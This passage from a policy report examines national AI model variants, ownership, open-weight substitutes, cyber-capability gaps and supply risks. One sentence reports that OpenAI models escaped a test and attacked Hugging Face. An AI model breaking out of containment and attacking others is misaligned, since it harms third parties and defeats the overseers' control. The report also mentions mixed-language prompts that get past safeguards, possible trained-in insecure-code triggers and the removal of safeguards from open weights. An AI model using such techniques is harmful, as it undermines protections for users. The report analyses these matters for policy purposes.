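A developer should test each finished model as well as approve the data and methods used to train it. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random starting point, the share of harmful requests the model obeyed typically varied by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. Two countries could therefore use identical data and methods and still get models that differ noticeably in safety.

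Testing also has to cover more than the national language, because many people mix languages in ordinary conversation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards in up to 40 percent of attempts. GPT-4 is old, but people will keep mixing languages. If a developer had ten national variants and tested each in English, the national language and a mix of both, it would need 30 rounds of tests, and another 30 whenever it updated the base model. Native speakers would have to read a sample of the answers, since automatic checkers can mislead.

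These costs are a reason to prefer lighter methods, such as instructions and retrieved documents. These can also change a model's behaviour and need tests, but an operator can remove them at once if something goes wrong.

Nikkumbh and colleagues removed about two thirds of the rise in flagged Korean answers with SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to avoid undoing the model's refusals. Adding 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, reduced the rise further but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A tax office might accept that, but a hospital or police laboratory might find it hard to work with.

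### Cultural fit and censorship

One argument for letting governments shape a model is that the standard version is not neutral. Singh and Sengupta draw on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian philosopher who argued that power depends partly on controlling a society's dominant ideas. On this view, a model that runs in India but reflects American values would leave India less sovereign than it appears. Another argument is that laws differ for legitimate reasons. A model that serves German schools has to respect German limits on Nazi propaganda, and an American company has no obvious right to overrule them.

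Local training does not guarantee cultural fit, however. Chae and colleagues tested ten models on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. The Thai version of Llama 3 answered 45.8 percent of the Thai questions correctly, compared with 47.1 percent for the original and 72.7 percent for GPT-4o. Native speakers found the Thai version much more fluent than the original, though the study had only 15 evaluators across six countries. A government that wants a model to answer questions about its history correctly may do better with a stronger general model and retrieval than with a weaker model trained domestically.

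The argument against national variants is that "local norms" can mean the preferences of whoever is in power. One person who worked on the UAE project told Albergotti that the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This claim rests on a single anonymous source, and OpenAI's published rules would forbid such a line in a consumer product. But G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the project is not very independent of the state. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the research group Freedom House rates the UAE "not free". They also quote OpenAI's reply that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal, a view OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in holding.

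Disclosure deals with only part of the problem. If ChatGPT tells a user that it has withheld an answer about gay rights because of local law, the user knows to look elsewhere. But a slanted model, such as one that describes every government policy a little too warmly, can answer every question without triggering a notice.

The method of localisation affects how easily outsiders could detect political changes to a model. Anyone who obtains a written instruction to avoid criticising the royal family can read it. If the same preference is trained into an adapter or a fine-tuned model, it is spread over millions of parameters, and an auditor has to infer it by putting the same questions to the local and global versions and comparing the answers. Developers could make such audits practical by giving independent researchers access to both versions and publishing the instructions they add for each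 country.

Albergotti expects states to find AI harder to censor than social media, because models are unpredictable and users can bypass their restrictions or switch to an open-weight model. That seems right for a student with a laptop, but it is less reassuring for a citizen who asks a ministry's official chatbot about a right to appeal and has no reason to suspect the answer.

### Ownership and retirement

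When a developer trains a variant on state data, the state would normally keep its rights in its documents, and the developer keeps its base model. An adapter can be a separate file, so a contract could give it to the state, but the state would still need the developer's permission to run it with the base model. With full fine-tuning, nobody can separate the state's contribution from the developer's weights, so giving the state the variant would also give it the developer's model.

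Developers have shown little wish to give countries ownership of their models. Meinhardt and colleagues describe OpenAI as selling access to AI capabilities rather than ownership, and observe that countries short of capital may trade good domestic data for that access, as Iceland did. KT's announcement, *KT unveils Korean-specialized, GPT-4o-powered SOTA K*, lists data sovereignty among the model's four principles, but control of the Korean data does not determine who owns the weights trained on them. Neither KT nor OpenAI appears to have published terms on ownership of the weights.

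Developers replace their models every few months, which creates problems for national variants when the model they are built on is retired. Instructions and documents can move to the new model with modest changes. An adapter adjusts one particular set of weights and would be meaningless or harmful if added to another, so the developer has to train a new one and repeat the safety tests. Full fine-tuning requires the same work on a larger scale. SOTA K is built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, and there is no public plan for SOTA K once GPT-4o is withdrawn.

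Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts under national control can drift as updates change its behaviour, so a state needs the staff to keep checking it. At a minimum, the state should keep its training examples, instructions and test questions in a form that any supplier could use. It could then commission a new variant based on another developer's model if the first developer refused or raised its price. A state with a disconnected site could also keep running the old variant, if its contract allows.

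The state may also want its data back. The developer can easily delete the documents, but traces of them may remain in its weights, and engineers have no dependable way to remove them without retraining the model. The state would have to rely on the developer's certificate of erasure, just as a developer relies on a host's certificate.

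## Open-weight and domestic models as substitutes

A government can avoid negotiating with the developer of a closed model by downloading an open-weight model, adapting it and running it in its own data centre. Nobody abroad can then withdraw it. More governments have considered this since the American order of June 2026 took two Claude models offline. They would give up some capability, and how much depends on the task.

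### What a downloaded model solves

If the Polish tax office installed Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3, on machines in Warsaw, taxpayers' letters would stay in Poland. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government, lists other benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: no data go back to the developer, the developer cannot change or retire the model, and the user pays only for computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that such a model can run without an internet connection. Some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and so have an interest in making this case.

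Most of the security terms in a hosting agreement also become unnecessary. The tax office still has to protect citizens' data and stop anyone tampering with the model, but it has no secret weights to guard. Ten countries could each install the model at two sites without changing the risk that someone steals a closed model. The conflict over revocation disappears too, because Moonshot gave up the power to revoke when it published the weights.

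Grogan makes the strongest claim for substitution, writing in March 2026 that open models had already matched commercial ones for most tasks.

### How far behind open models are

Measurements since then put open models a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each leading open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. These were the results on 3 December:

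| Model | Score | When a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | 93 days earlier (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 177 days earlier (Claude Fable 5) |

Fable 5 is one of the two models the US government blocked in June. Less than five months later, a ministry that had lost access to it could download a model with a higher score.

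The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, was 130. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, though a foreign ministry could not have bought those.

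Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October) found that the best open-weight model for this work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show whether the gap has widened since July.

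*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its newer model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A cyber-defence agency would therefore probably not choose this model, even though it is the open model closest to the frontier overall.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

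The most detailed official evidence on a near-frontier open model comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such work. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

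The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The agencies also switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers do not get that version, so the gap between Kimi K3 and a model that a foreign agency could buy may be smaller than the measured gap.

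A defender can sometimes use an open model when a closed one would refuse to help. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The July scores are already out of date. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

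### The hardware needed

The weights are free to download, but running them is expensive. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a group of at least 64 chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model, according to Maier, so its hardware requirements are probably similar.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. That is $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, a group of 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million and draw roughly 100 kilowatts. A ministry with ten such groups would pay $19 million to $32 million, plus staff and a building. It would probably also pay more per chip than a company buying 100,000.

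A government can rent the machines instead, but if it rents from an American cloud company, that company could cut off the service even though the weights are public. A government that owns its chips still depends on foreign suppliers, though losing them would take longer to have an effect. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the national computing projects it tracks. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

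An office that can accept a model behind the frontier needs much less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A model a year behind may be good enough for sorting letters.

### What states have built

By June 2026, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index listed 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. Infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Disclosed investment is much more concentrated, with the UAE and Japan accounting for nearly two thirds of it.

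Many of these projects depend on foreign companies. When CNAS launched the index in April, about 70 percent of the infrastructure and model projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. By the August update, the share with a foreign partner had fallen to 63 percent, but four-fifths of those still involved an American company, so American companies take part in about half of the projects. Some partners may be undisclosed, in which case the true figures would be higher.

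A country can train a model from scratch or adapt a foreign open-weight one. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of model projects now start from scratch, the highest share so far. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's size, and all lag far behind the frontier. Meta's Llama is the most common choice among projects that adapt a foreign model and disclose which one they used. The table gives some examples.

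| Model | Country | Largest version (parameters) | Origin | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Switzerland | 70 billion | From scratch | Translation of confidential documents in the canton of Ticino |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 519 billion | From scratch | General work in Korean and English |
| Sarvam | India | 105 billion | From scratch | Indian-language services in health and education |
| Falcon | UAE | 180 billion | From scratch | General-purpose |
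| K2-Think | UAE | 32 billion | Adapts Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Problems that need step-by-step reasoning |

The South Korean model A.X K1 shows how much a well-resourced country can do alone. A group led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, then released the weights for anyone to use commercially. Woodward and Rogoyski treat clusters of 100,000 chips, about 65 times as many, as normal for frontier work.

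Apertus is the best example of a model below the frontier doing useful government work. Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model was better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is also an open-weight model, so the comparison does not show how much quality Ticino gave up by avoiding a closed one.

A national model's name does not always show that it is built on a foreign one. K2-Think, a flagship Emirati model released months after Stargate UAE was announced, is built on a Chinese model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists Llama as a base for national models in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile. Poland's PLLuM builds at least partly on models from the French developer Mistral. Such a model can still protect a government from a sudden cutoff, because the base model's foreign developer cannot recall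 the weights.

### What a smaller state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski consider training frontier models out of reach for states that start with little capability. They list what such states could buy instead, with rough costs.

| Form of sovereignty | What the state gets | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
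| Data and governance | Control of national data; legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Needs that the market neglects |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars per year | Inability to judge or use AI systems |

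The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates taken from other work, so they are of little use for budgeting, but they do show that adapting a model costs far less than running it for a whole government. A small state could therefore have an impressive national model but lack adequate computing facilities to run it.

Only the option in the inference row protects against a cutoff. The domestic machines could run an open-weight model or a licensed closed one, though the closed model would add a copy that has to be kept secret. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, to store an open-weight model as a fallback, and to test switching over regularly. Officials would then still have a service, though a weaker one, after another order like the one in June.

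Even Britain, which is much better placed than most countries, is pursuing these forms of sovereignty rather than trying to match frontier models. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer that draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

### Safeguards and Chinese origin

Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, and some models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology.

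Weak safeguards are a stronger objection to publishing a dangerous model than to a ministry using one that is already public. A criminal can download Kimi K3 whether or not the Polish tax office uses it. But government demand might encourage developers to publish more capable models and so add to the danger. The hardware needed to run the largest open models gives some protection for now, since Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

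The tax office would also have to do safety work that the developer of a closed model normally does. It would need its own filters and logs, and someone to watch for newly discovered flaws. When a developer fixes an open model, the fix reaches only the users who install it.

The best open models are Chinese, which worries many governments. Some of their concerns apply to a Chinese online service but not to a local copy. For example, a model on a disconnected machine in Seoul could not send users' data to China. But its answers may still reflect Chinese political restrictions, and its developer could in principle have trained it to write insecure code in certain situations. Testers can look for such behaviour but cannot rule it out by inspecting the model's trillions of weights.

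Governments differ on how much it matters that a model is Chinese. CNAS found national projects that use Alibaba's Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Several of these countries are close partners of the United States. A government that refuses Chinese models can use Amazon's Ergo, but this adds roughly three months of delay by Raschka's measure. Although Amazon is American, the US government could not remotely switch off a copy of Ergo that a foreign ministry had already installed.

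### Whether the supply will last

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public responses. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It accepted stricter rules for government use of models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but opposed extending them to public weights that an American company hosts itself. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The leading closed-model developers did not sign it at first, and that week OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington.

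An American ban on an open-weight model could not delete copies already stored in Poland, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. A Polish company that depends on American customers might also stop using it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state's closed-model supplier and its open-weight fallback could then both be subject to US government decisions. They recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights on local disks, with enough chips to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service.

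China could also restrict its developers' future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Developers may also stop releasing open models for their own reasons. Chavez reports that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. Many national models are based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

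In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work. Epoch AI listed the model as open-weight by mid-October, so the delay lasted about two months at most. If such delays become normal, open models will be further behind in the fields where developers are most cautious.

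A government can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, but the model will fall further behind the frontier. If no better open model appeared for a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind by December 2027. National projects could not easily fill the gap because their models are far less capable than Kimi, although Chavez found that 43 of 50 such projects had released their weights or planned to.

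### Fewer closed copies or better terms

An open model may reduce demand for copies of closed models, or it may only help governments get better terms from closed developers. The evidence for reduced demand is mostly indirect. CNAS reports that more countries are training their own models because they fear losing access to foreign ones. About half of the projects it added for the first half of 2026 had no disclosed foreign partner. But a project to build a national model does not show that the government dropped a request for a closed one.

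Companies have gone further in using open-weight models. In a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of responding companies ran most of their live AI work on them. The Little Tech Association cited the survey while lobbying for open models, and start-ups can change suppliers more easily than ministries can.

Open-weight and domestic models are most likely to replace closed frontier models in routine work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicts that open models will spread mainly through repetitive automated tasks, which make up much of a tax office's work. But the article also observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many users continue to pay for them.

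Governments with domestic models have continued to buy closed ones. The UAE has Falcon and K2-Think, yet Abu Dhabi signed new agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. South Korea has both A.X K1 and KT's version of GPT-4o. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes countries developing domestic models while seeking assured access to foreign ones. This is fairly strong evidence that domestic models don't fully replace closed ones, though nobody knows how many closed copies these governments would have wanted if they had no alternative.

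A government could also send ordinary requests to the newest closed model abroad and keep an open model at home as a fallback for confidential work. This would avoid the risk of theft that comes with keeping a local copy of the closed model. This arrangement would not satisfy an agency that must process all its data at home and also needs the best available model.

The same arrangement competes with a developer's offer to guarantee an older version of its closed model on disconnected machines. If the closed version is more than about three months old, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matches it for general work and needs no licence or guarded weights. The closed version might still be worth having for cyber defence, where open models are further behind, or for a government that will not use a Chinese model.

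A government's bargaining position depends on how much it would lose by walking away. As the gap between closed models and open-weight or domestic ones narrows, the government has less reason to accept a remote switch or intrusive inspections in exchange for a closed model. Developers also benefit, because they can refuse a risky installation knowing that the customer has a reasonable alternative.

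There is little evidence that open models have improved governments' terms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the success of the American export programme may depend on how well it meets demands for sovereignty. The programme allows some foreign open-weight models in its packages, which suggests that officials feel some pressure. But there appears to be no public case of a government using Kimi or a national model to win a longer notice period or custody of the keys. Such terms are usually secret, so a success might never become known. A threat to switch would be more convincing if the ministry making it had already run its work on the open model for a week.
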